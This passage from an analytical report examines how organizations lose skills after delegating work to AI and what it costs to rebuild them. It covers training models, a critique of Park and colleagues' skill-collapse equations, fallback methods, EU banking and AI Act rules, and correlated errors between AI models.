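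Skill is hard to measure directly, so Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest looking for warning signs in how people work. A manager can ask whether staff still know what the program is doing, keep up with the rules it applies and check its output. All three had lapsed at the firm before anyone removed the program.

Noticing a loss was not always enough to prevent trouble. The American nuclear agency and the Canadian government both knew about their losses in advance and still had problems.

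People did not know about some of the tasks they had to take back, such as recording depreciation differences at the Finnish firm or controlling the hidden feature of the Fogbank process. A plan for taking a function back can't include tasks that nobody knows about, so its schedule will tend to be too short.

Recovery also tended to depend on very few people or on the former supplier. The accounting firm depended on its supplier after its one trained expert left. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that such dependence gives a supplier more bargaining power. They think the accountants let their knowledge lapse partly because the vendor still had it and delivered it with each update, so it did not seem lost.

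### What the faster recoveries had in common

The cases differ most clearly in whether people somewhere were still doing the work, as the British track workers and the Ukrainian line crews were. The number of people involved seems to matter less than whether they have to learn anything. It also helped if the old arrangement kept running in the meantime, as it did for the US tax system and the warheads but not for the Canadian payroll. Recovery was also easier when the knowledge did not go out of date and the job needed little current information, as with the sextant.

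Eleven cases that differ in so many ways are too few to separate these influences properly. The two most expensive recoveries, the tax system and the Canadian payroll, were also large software projects, which often run late for reasons unrelated to lost skill. The first difference has the best support, because it explains results in railways, electricity and navigation that otherwise have little in common.

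### How long it takes to train 500 people

Suppose an organization needs 500 trained people to perform a function, and each expert can train three others in a year. The number of trained people then quadruples every year, so that after *t* years

trained people = starting experts × 4^*t*.

| Starting experts | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | **800** | | |
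| 10 | 40 | 160 | **640** | |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | **512** |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Starting from 50 experts takes two years, from 10 it takes three, and from two it takes four. Losing 40 of the 50 experts therefore adds only one year, but if the organization loses the last two, the method no longer works. It would first have to get some experts by working from records, calling back retirees or hiring from elsewhere. If that took two years, as relearning Fogbank did, and produced 10 experts, the whole job would take five.

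The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that nobody leaves, that trainees can teach as soon as they finish, and that experts do nothing but teach. It also assumes that enough recruits are available and that they can learn the job in a year. The next table relaxes three of these assumptions, one at a time.

| Years to reach 500 | From 50 experts | From 10 | From 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 2 | 3 | 4 |
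| A fifth of the trained people leave every year | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| New people work for a year before they teach | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Experts have other work and can train only one person a year | 4 | 6 | 8 |

People leaving makes little difference because the group is growing so fast. The limits on teaching matter far more. If new people have to work for a year before teaching and each teacher can take only one trainee at a time, the organization needs five years starting from 50 experts, eight from 10 and 12 from two. If the job takes three years to learn and each expert trains three people in each three-year round, the original times triple to six, nine and 12 years.

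RAND, an American research institute, built a more realistic model in 2007 for the US Navy, which faced several years without a new submarine to design. In the model, newcomers work slowly at first, and experienced staff get less done because they are mentoring. In one illustration, a design office keeps 25 people through a gap and then needs 100. It can grow by at most 25 percent a year, and recruits start at half productivity and take eight years to become fully productive. Staff numbers peak about four years later than the work requires. An organization limited to 25 percent growth a year would need 11 years to grow from 50 people to 500, and 18 years to grow from 10 to 500.

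Two experts would still be a very thin reserve. At Carderock, a Navy research center that supports submarine design, specialists estimated that preserving their design capability would take 170 people, about half the 349 needed to support a full design. They had an incentive to estimate high, since the number determined their funding. But even a much smaller core would have to cover many specialties, because an expert in hull shapes can't train people to silence machinery. In the 500-person estimate, everyone does the same job, which is the easiest case.

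### When taking a function back is worth it

An organization that is able to take a function back may still be better off leaving it with the machine. A simple rule is to take it back only if

expected harm of continuing > cost of rebuilding + losses while rebuilding.

The harm of continuing is the expected harm from the AI's mistakes beyond what trained people's mistakes would cause, so a 5 percent yearly chance of a failure costing $60 million counts as $3 million a year. Rebuilding costs include recruiting, training and piecing together the records. The losses while rebuilding are the delays and beginners' mistakes. If the AI keeps working until the staff are ready, the harm it does in the meantime happens either way and can be left out. If people cost more than the AI after they take over, as they did at the accounting firm, that extra cost also belongs on the right-hand side.

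Suppose a public agency has handed its benefit claims to an AI system, and the agency counts the harm over the ten years after its own staff would be ready to take the claims back. These figures are invented.

| Years since the handover | Cost of rebuilding | Losses while rebuilding | Most harm per year the agency would put up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | $1 million | $0.5 million |
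| 5 | $15 million | $5 million | $2 million |
| 15 | $40 million | $20 million | $6 million |

If the AI's mistakes cost $3 million a year, the agency should take the function back in year five, because spending $20 million would avoid $30 million of harm. In year 15 the same mistakes still add up to $30 million, but taking the function back would cost $60 million, so by the same rule the agency should keep an AI it would have stopped using ten years earlier. A supplier that understood this could raise its price or let quality slip without losing the contract.

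Waiting for a clearer case for taking a function back doesn't help if the cost of rebuilding keeps rising. If an AI's mistakes cost $1.5 million a year, that is slightly too little to justify rebuilding in year five and far too little in year 15. Unless the AI gets worse, or the agency rebuilds some of its capacity for another reason, taking the function back will never be worth the cost.

The left-hand side of the rule is also harder to estimate than the right. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people may one day be able to delegate a task but not accurately judge the result. An agency in that position might not know whether the AI's mistakes cost $1 million a year or $10 million. It could much more easily get a quote for training courses, and people who set budgets tend to give a definite cost more weight than an uncertain harm, as they did in Canada's payroll project.

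Figures for the cost of rebuilding are scarce. *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007), a summary of the RAND study, found that keeping some submarine designers through the gap was cheaper than letting them go and rebuilding the workforce later. The cheapest number to keep was about 800 if one shipyard designed the next submarine and 1,050 if the other did. These numbers include people who had other submarine work anyway, and they shift by a few hundred depending on when the next design starts and how much work it involves.

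The result comes from a model. The Navy was also fairly sure it would need another submarine, whereas an organization that has handed a function to AI may never want it back. If the organization puts the chance of wanting it back at one in five, it should count only a fifth of the future savings, and keeping people might then cost more than it saves. The researchers also mention the practical problem of finding the designers work that keeps their skills sharp.

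### A model that predicts collapse

Park and colleagues try to predict when people will lose an ability for good. Their model follows two quantities between 0 and 1. *H* is human capability, with 1 meaning full competence, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The first equation says how fast capability changes:

change in *H* = *a*(*H* + *e*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *bHD*.

The first part is learning, which happens at a rate *a* and only on the tasks people still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The small number *e*, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The second part is forgetting, which happens at a rate *b* and increases with delegation.

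The second equation covers delegation:

change in *D* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*c*(*K* − *H*) + *sD*].

Here *K* is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others around them delegate. The constants *c* and *s* set the strength of these two effects.

Together, the equations describe a feedback loop in which delegation erodes skill and lost skill leads to more delegation. As long as *K* is below 1, there are two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people end up either fully capable and delegating nothing, or with no capability and delegating everything.

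The threshold of 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people, with some randomness added. If *K* is below 0.80, average capability stays above 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when *K* is 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to about 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues put the threshold where the curve is steepest, and changing the model's other settings moved it only between about 0.82 and 0.92. (They also find that compulsory practice preserves some of the lost capability.)

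The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about a tenth of their tasks. The outcome depends on this starting point, so the threshold probably does too. An AI with a *K* of 0.85 is only slightly better than these people but would be far better than beginners. The simulation also has a setting for how broad the AI's abilities are, which affects the threshold but appears in neither equation.

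### How well the evidence supports the model

To estimate how fast people forget, Park and colleagues used studies from education, medicine, navigation and aviation. Each of these supplied a single data point. In the Turkish school trial, for example, students who had used an ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower after four sessions, so the model sets

*b* = −ln(1 − 0.17) / 4 = 0.047 per session.

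Park and colleagues acknowledge that fitting one unknown to one observation always gives a perfect fit, and that many other models would fit the same number equally well. The 17 percent is also a gap between two groups of students, and may reflect things one group never learned.

The aviation figure has a different problem. In a study the paper cites, 38 percent of pilots failed a test of situational awareness, and the model treats this as a 38 percent loss of capability. But a failure rate doesn't measure how much skill pilots have lost. If the pass mark is 60 and every pilot slips from 62 to 58, all of them fail, though each has lost only about 6 percent of their score. If a few pilots forget everything and the rest forget nothing, the failure rate is low.

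Park and colleagues measure the AI's capability with benchmark scores. They divide a model's score by that of human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, and take the average. By this measure GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Park and colleagues treat these values as upper bounds, and a model that can pass a bar exam cannot necessarily run a legal department. Nobody has measured human capability on the same scale, which the comparison of *K* with *H* requires. The scores therefore do not establish that people have been living above the threshold for more than three years, as a literal reading would suggest.

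The model did better in one broader test, fitting 102 average math scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 with only three adjustable numbers. But that test used internet adoption in place of delegation, so it left out the second equation and can't show whether the loop exists or where its threshold is. Park and colleagues say the threshold is a hypothesis that follows from their equations and that nobody has observed it.

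### Is the loss irreversible?

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. They argue that someone starting from nothing learns at a rate of only *a* × *e*, so recovery takes roughly 1/(*ae*), or 100/*a* when *e* = 0.01.

That would be right if learning never sped up. But in their equation people learn faster as they gain skill. With delegation set to zero, the equation has an exact solution. The time to get from capability *H*₀ to *H*₁ is

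*t* = ln[(*H*₁ + *e*)(1 − *H*₀) / ((*H*₀ + *e*)(1 − *H*₁))] / (*a*(1 + *e*)).

| Starting capability | Time to reach 0.8 | In time units, with *a* = 0.05 as in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4/*a* | 27 |
| 0.05 | 4.1/*a* | 82 |
| 0 | 5.9/*a* | 119 |

So even from zero, recovery is about 17 times faster than 100/*a*. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 time units for recovery from zero to 0.5, but solving the equation gives 92. Elsewhere the paper reports a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same value of *e*, which is much closer to 92 than to 2,000.

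Regaining the skill takes about as long as losing it. At the simulation's forgetting rate of 0.03, the skill of people who delegate everything falls from 0.8 to 0.05 in 92 time units. If they then stop delegating, it climbs back in 82.

These results can't be converted into years, because the learning rate and the time unit both vary. The learning rate is 0.05 in the simulation, 0.013 in the fit to math scores and 1 in the fits to single studies. At 0.013, recovery from zero would take 457 units. If the units are years, recovery would take centuries, but forgetting is just as slow in that fit. A decade of total delegation would lower capability from 0.64 to about 0.61, and eight years of practice would restore it.

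The trap in the model comes mostly from the second equation, which has no term for people deciding to stop delegating. Delegation keeps rising as long as the AI is better than people, and at *D* = 1 nobody practices, so nobody learns, however much time passes.

A second model, from *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), points to the same conclusion. It also uses one equation for skill and one for delegation, but leaves out social pressure. If people always delegate the same share of tasks, their skill settles at a single level, whatever skill they start with. With the paper's default settings, delegating half of all tasks leaves them with a third of full skill. They would recover if they delegated less.

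In Huang and Vishnoi's model, two separate outcomes appear only when people adjust how much they delegate according to how well the AI performs. With the same settings, a person who matches the AI's skill of 0.5 ends up with no skill if they start out delegating slightly more than a third of tasks, but eventually reaches full skill if they start slightly below a third. Beginners can end up with no skill at much lower levels of delegation. A better AI makes more people dependent, but there is no particular capability, such as 0.85, at which everyone loses their skill. Huang and Vishnoi describe the model as qualitative and have not fitted it to data on real people.

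Neither model includes teachers. Learners in both models improve through practice alone, so anyone who stops delegating eventually recovers. In the staffing estimate, an organization with no experts left never recovers by training alone. The models may be more accurate than the estimate for a skill such as mental arithmetic, but practice at making Fogbank or reading a scan is not much use until someone knows what a good result looks like.

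## Keeping a fallback: methods, rules and cost

Rebuilding an ability can take years, and it takes longest when nobody is left to teach it. An organization can avoid much of this delay by keeping some fallback capacity while the AI does the work.

| Method | What it protects | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without the AI | Skill | Slower or worse work on that share | Studies of skill retention, one simulation |
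| Unannounced switch-off drills | Procedures and chains of command | Lost output on drill days | Hospitals and factories after cyberattacks |
| A retained core of experts who teach | Tacit knowledge and the training pipeline | Salaries | Sextant teachers, RAND's submarine model |
| Old and new systems in parallel | All four parts, while it lasts | Paying for both | The US tax agency compared with Canada's payroll |
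| Records that an outsider has tested | Records and operational state | Staff time | Failed attempts to work from untested instructions |

No one seems to have tested these methods in an organization that has left a whole function to AI. The evidence comes from older technology, single skills and models.

### Practice and drills

Park and colleagues used their model of skill loss to simulate a rule requiring people to do a fixed share of their work without AI. In this simulation, the AI's capability is 0.9, where 1 is full competence, and people start at about 0.8.

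| Share of work without AI | Capability people end up with |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The researchers recommend the 20 percent rule, or one day a week, because it leaves people with 92 percent more capability than having no rule. But people's capability is then 0.305, well under half the starting level. Only the 40 percent rule raises it above 0.5, the level the researchers treat as resilient. These results come from a model, and nobody has tried the rule on real staff.

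Park and colleagues estimate that working without AI one day a week lowers productivity by about 20 percent that day, or 4 percent over the week. That looks low for their scenario. If output is proportional to capability, a person with a capability of 0.305 produces about a third as much as an AI at 0.9, so the week's output falls by about 13 percent.

Experienced staff may need much less practice than this. Casner and colleagues tested airline pilots who rarely practiced flying by hand and found that they had kept most of the skill. An employer would have to test staff to find the right share of cases for them to handle unaided. It should probably pick those cases at random, since staff who choose their own may choose easy ones.

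Concentrating the practice in a few people may work better than spreading it thinly. In the simulation, when 100 people each do a tenth of their work unaided, their skill ends up at 0.218. If ten of them did the same total amount of unaided work by never using AI, the model's equations imply that those ten would keep their full skill.

In a switch-off drill, managers turn off the AI without warning and staff carry on without it. This tests whether anyone knows who is in charge, where the records are and which work comes first. Canada's payroll officials never tested their emergency plan, and a drill would have shown them how little it contained. A useful drill has a pass mark, such as paying the 50 most urgent claims correctly by the end of the day. To limit the danger, a hospital could start with one ward on a quiet day and leave the AI running where a supervisor can see it.

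Drills provide very little practice, though. Four one-day drills a year take up less than 2 percent of working time. Park and colleagues also simulated random AI failures and found that people ended up at 0.127 if the AI never failed, 0.16 if it was down 5 percent of the time and 0.346 if it was down 25 percent of the time. In the model, failures help only by forcing people to practice, an effect Park and colleagues describe as the system benefiting from disorder. Scheduled sessions can provide the same practice without the disruption.

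### Experts, parallel running and tested records

A retained core of experts preserves tacit knowledge and can train others if the organization needs more people. Its members need real cases to work on and successors to replace them. If a core of ten loses one member a year, it has to train one newcomer a year, which also keeps the experts in practice as teachers. For a simple skill, the core can be as small as one person, like the quartermaster who kept teaching the sextant on his ship after the US Navy had dropped it.

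Running the old and new systems in parallel protects skills, staff, records and institutions. It also lets managers compare the two systems' decisions case by case before they depend on the new one. The tax agency did this. Canada gave up its old payroll system within two months and could not go back to it. Few organizations will pay for two systems indefinitely, and people's skills start to fade when the old one closes. Leaving one office, or one type of case, to people is cheaper and can be permanent.

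An organization can test its records by giving them to someone who has never done the job and counting the questions that person has to ask. Suppose an outsider works through 40 cases in two weeks and asks 30 questions. The organization adds the answers to the records, and a second outsider doing the same work asks only eight. The test costs four weeks' wages and takes up the time of someone who can answer the questions, so the organization has to run it while such a person still works there. Even well-tested records will probably shorten training but not replace teachers. Collins found no one who had built a TEA laser from written sources alone.

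### What banking rules require

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which took effect in January 2025, covers banks and other financial firms that depend on outside technology suppliers. It would normally apply to an AI system that a bank rents from another company. For every technology service that supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its clients. This includes a written exit plan that is "sufficiently tested" and a way to move the service to another supplier or back in house. The contract must also include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps providing the service.

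DORA also requires contracts to provide for the return of the firm's data in an accessible format if the supplier goes bankrupt or the contract ends. It is less clear whether this would cover notes an AI agent had made for itself.

RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* explains that a supplementary regulation requires a documented exit plan for each relevant contract, but DORA sets no single deadline for completing an exit. It adds that legal teams often finish their part early and leave operations staff with an unworkable timetable.

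Enforcement is still at an early stage. Tuominen (2026), a member of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, writes in *Upgrading banks’ capacity to deal with digital risks* that some banks are behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity. Supervisors are checking this through on-site inspections. Since January 2026, EU authorities have also directly overseen 19 critical suppliers. They can fine a supplier that withholds information or resists an inspection up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover per day for up to six months, which adds up to at most about two days' turnover.

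The first annual report under DORA shows the need for such rules. It traced a third of technology failures to outside companies (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). In October 2026 the EU's banking regulator issued further guidelines for large banks on supplier outages and on suppliers that can no longer provide a critical service (Hodge, 2026, *EU banking regulator issues new TPRM guidelines for large banks, FS firms*).

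Britain takes a similar approach. In a 2021 statement on outsourcing, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, said it expected them to have a tested exit plan for each important contract. The plan has to cover a sudden exit after a supplier fails as well as an orderly one. In 2019, British regulators had fined a small bank, Raphaels, almost £1.9 million. A supplier's systems had failed on Christmas Eve 2015, leaving more than 3,000 customers unable to use their cards, and the bank had not properly understood the supplier's backup arrangements.

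None of these rules requires a bank to employ people who could do the work by hand. A bank can comply by finding a second supplier, and "in house" can mean running similar software on its own computers.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Under the current text (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it "in a safe state". They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

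Stopping a benefits system leaves claims unpaid, however, and the article does not require overseers to be able to assess claims themselves. It comes closest to this with systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, where two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it. In confirming a match, they do part of the system's job. The law allows exceptions to this rule for police and border authorities.

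Another article requires organizations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. This requirement does not explicitly include the ability to do the underlying work, though a strict regulator might read it that way.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It will apply from December 2, 2027, to high-risk uses listed in the act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products, such as machinery, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The EU delayed it partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and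 August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, objects that such rules assume the overseer is competent, even though using the AI weakens that competence. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that AI drafted and gradually loses the judgment that came from drafting them. The article calls for required practice without AI and for overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system.

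Regulators could build on existing rules. Banks already have to test their exit plans, so a supervisor could ask that each test include a sample of work that people complete without the supplier. Pilots do something similar in their regular checks.

### A budget for a team of 100

Suppose an AI system replaces a team of 100 people who cost $100,000 each per year. The organization keeps ten of them, for $1 million a year, and runs quarterly drills for $50,000 each. This fallback costs $1.2 million a year, or $12 million over ten years.

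After ten years, the organization may have to stop using AI for this work and rebuild the team. Assume again that every trained person can train three others a year and newcomers can teach as soon as they finish. If the organization has kept ten experts, it will have 40 trained people after one year and can complete the team of 100 in the second. If it has kept nobody, it first spends two years and $4 million finding or creating ten experts. Each person added to the team, including the first ten, also costs a year's pay, and work left undone or done badly costs $10 million a year until the team is complete. All these figures are invented.

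| | Ten experts retained | Nobody retained |
|---|---|---|
| Time to rebuild | 2 years | 4 years |
| Finding the first experts | $0 | $4 million |
| Training | $9 million | $10 million |
| Losses while rebuilding | $20 million | $40 million |
| Total | $29 million | $54 million |

The core saves $25 million if the organization needs it. It pays for itself only if

chance of needing it > cost of the fallback / saving if needed = 12 / 25 = 48 percent.

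If the chance is one in five, the expected saving is $5 million, which is less than half of what the fallback costs. The organization would then do better to keep no fallback staff for this function.

The answer changes if interruptions do more damage. The next table shows the expected saving, in bold where it exceeds the $12 million cost.

| Losses per year while rebuilding | 5% chance of need | 20% chance | 50% chance |
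|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.3 million | $5 million | **$12.5 million** |
| $30 million | $3.3 million | **$13 million** | **$32.5 million** |
| $100 million | $10.3 million | **$41 million** | **$102.5 million** |

The estimate somewhat undervalues the core, which could also handle the most urgent tenth of the work during a short outage. Its members may do useful work in normal times too, such as settling cases that the AI can't. If they spend half their time on work that the organization would have paid for anyway, the fallback costs $7 million instead of $12 million, and the break-even chance in the first example falls from 48 to 28 percent. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that ten people can keep their skills for a decade and then teach at full speed, and it does not discount savings that are ten years away.

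### When people do the work much worse than the AI

Humans may be so much worse than the AI at a task that falling back on them would be dangerous. The World Economic Forum article reports that experts answer about 65 percent of the questions correctly on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science, while the best model in 2026 gets about 94 percent, so the experts make almost six times as many mistakes. Test results don't necessarily carry over to jobs, but the gap may be just as wide in some of them.

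Suppose an AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases and people are wrong in 5 percent. If people handle 2,000 of 10,000 real cases a year unaided to stay in practice, they will make about 80 more mistakes than the AI would have. A hospital could avoid most of that harm by having doctors record their own diagnosis, then showing them the AI's answer before anyone treats the patient. This takes extra time, but it gives the hospital a running measure of how well its doctors work alone.

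During an outage the AI is unavailable, so a human fallback should be compared with having no service, not with the AI. Ukraine's line crews ran the grid less well than the automation had, but customers had electricity. A fallback is worth using when its mistakes do less harm than waiting, which is true of emergency care but probably not of a routine scan that can wait a week. When people take a function back because they suspect the AI is making serious hidden errors, the AI's measured accuracy is not a reliable guide.

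The objection is right for some functions. People could not keep 163 million tax accounts by hand, and nobody should spend money practicing for it. An organization that hands over a function like this should assume that people will never do it again, and decide how much authority to give the AI on that basis.

Practice also takes time from learning other things. Park and colleagues tested this in a two-skill version of their model. When people put all the time that AI saved them on the first skill into the second, their average capability rose slightly. But this worked only while the AI was bad at the second skill, and people lost both skills once it was good at both.

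### Competitors that keep no fallback

Paying for a fallback may put an organization at a competitive disadvantage. If the AI in the budget example costs $2 million a year, the fallback raises the total to $3.2 million, 60 percent more for the same output. A rival with no fallback can charge less as long as nothing goes wrong. The pressure also exists inside organizations, as at the Finnish accounting firm, where everyday work took priority over training.

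A rule that applies to everyone removes much of this disadvantage. A French bank does not lose business to a German one by planning its exit from a supplier, because DORA requires both to have a plan. But the bank may still compete with firms outside the EU, and governments worry about burdening their own industries. Lewis Silkin says the law that postponed Article 14 was partly meant to reduce the regulatory burden.

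Organizations could also share the cost. If ten firms pay for a common pool of 20 experts, each pays $200,000 a year instead of the $1 million it would spend on ten of its own. This works well if the firms need help at different times, but if all ten use the same AI supplier and it fails, they will all need help at once and each will get only two experts. Banks are already moving toward relying on the same suppliers. Tuominen notes that they depend on a handful of cloud companies and that cloud services grew from about 4 percent of their technology budgets in 2021 to 17 percent in 2025.

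### A second AI as the fallback

A second AI system from another company would be cheaper than people, could handle the full volume and would not lose the skill through disuse. If the first supplier goes bankrupt, raises its prices or has an outage, a second AI is probably the better fallback, provided it runs on separate equipment and can read the records. DORA allows this solution.

A backup system is less useful when it shares faults with the main one. If each system fails 1 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail at once 0.01 percent of the time. But if a tenth of each system's failures come from causes that make both fail, that rises to about 0.11 percent, or 11 times as often. Two AI companies may use the same cloud provider or train on much of the same text, and an attack that works on one model may also work on another.

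Studies have found overlapping errors in both conventional software and AI models. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 AI models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An organization would naturally choose the two best models it could find, which makes their errors more likely to overlap.

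An organization can reduce the overlap by choosing a backup that works differently, such as an older program with fixed rules. The backup would handle fewer cases, but it would probably have different faults.

A second AI also does not help people who have stopped trusting AI systems in general. Even in ordinary use, two systems will sometimes give different answers to the same case, and an organization where nobody still understands the work cannot tell which answer is right.
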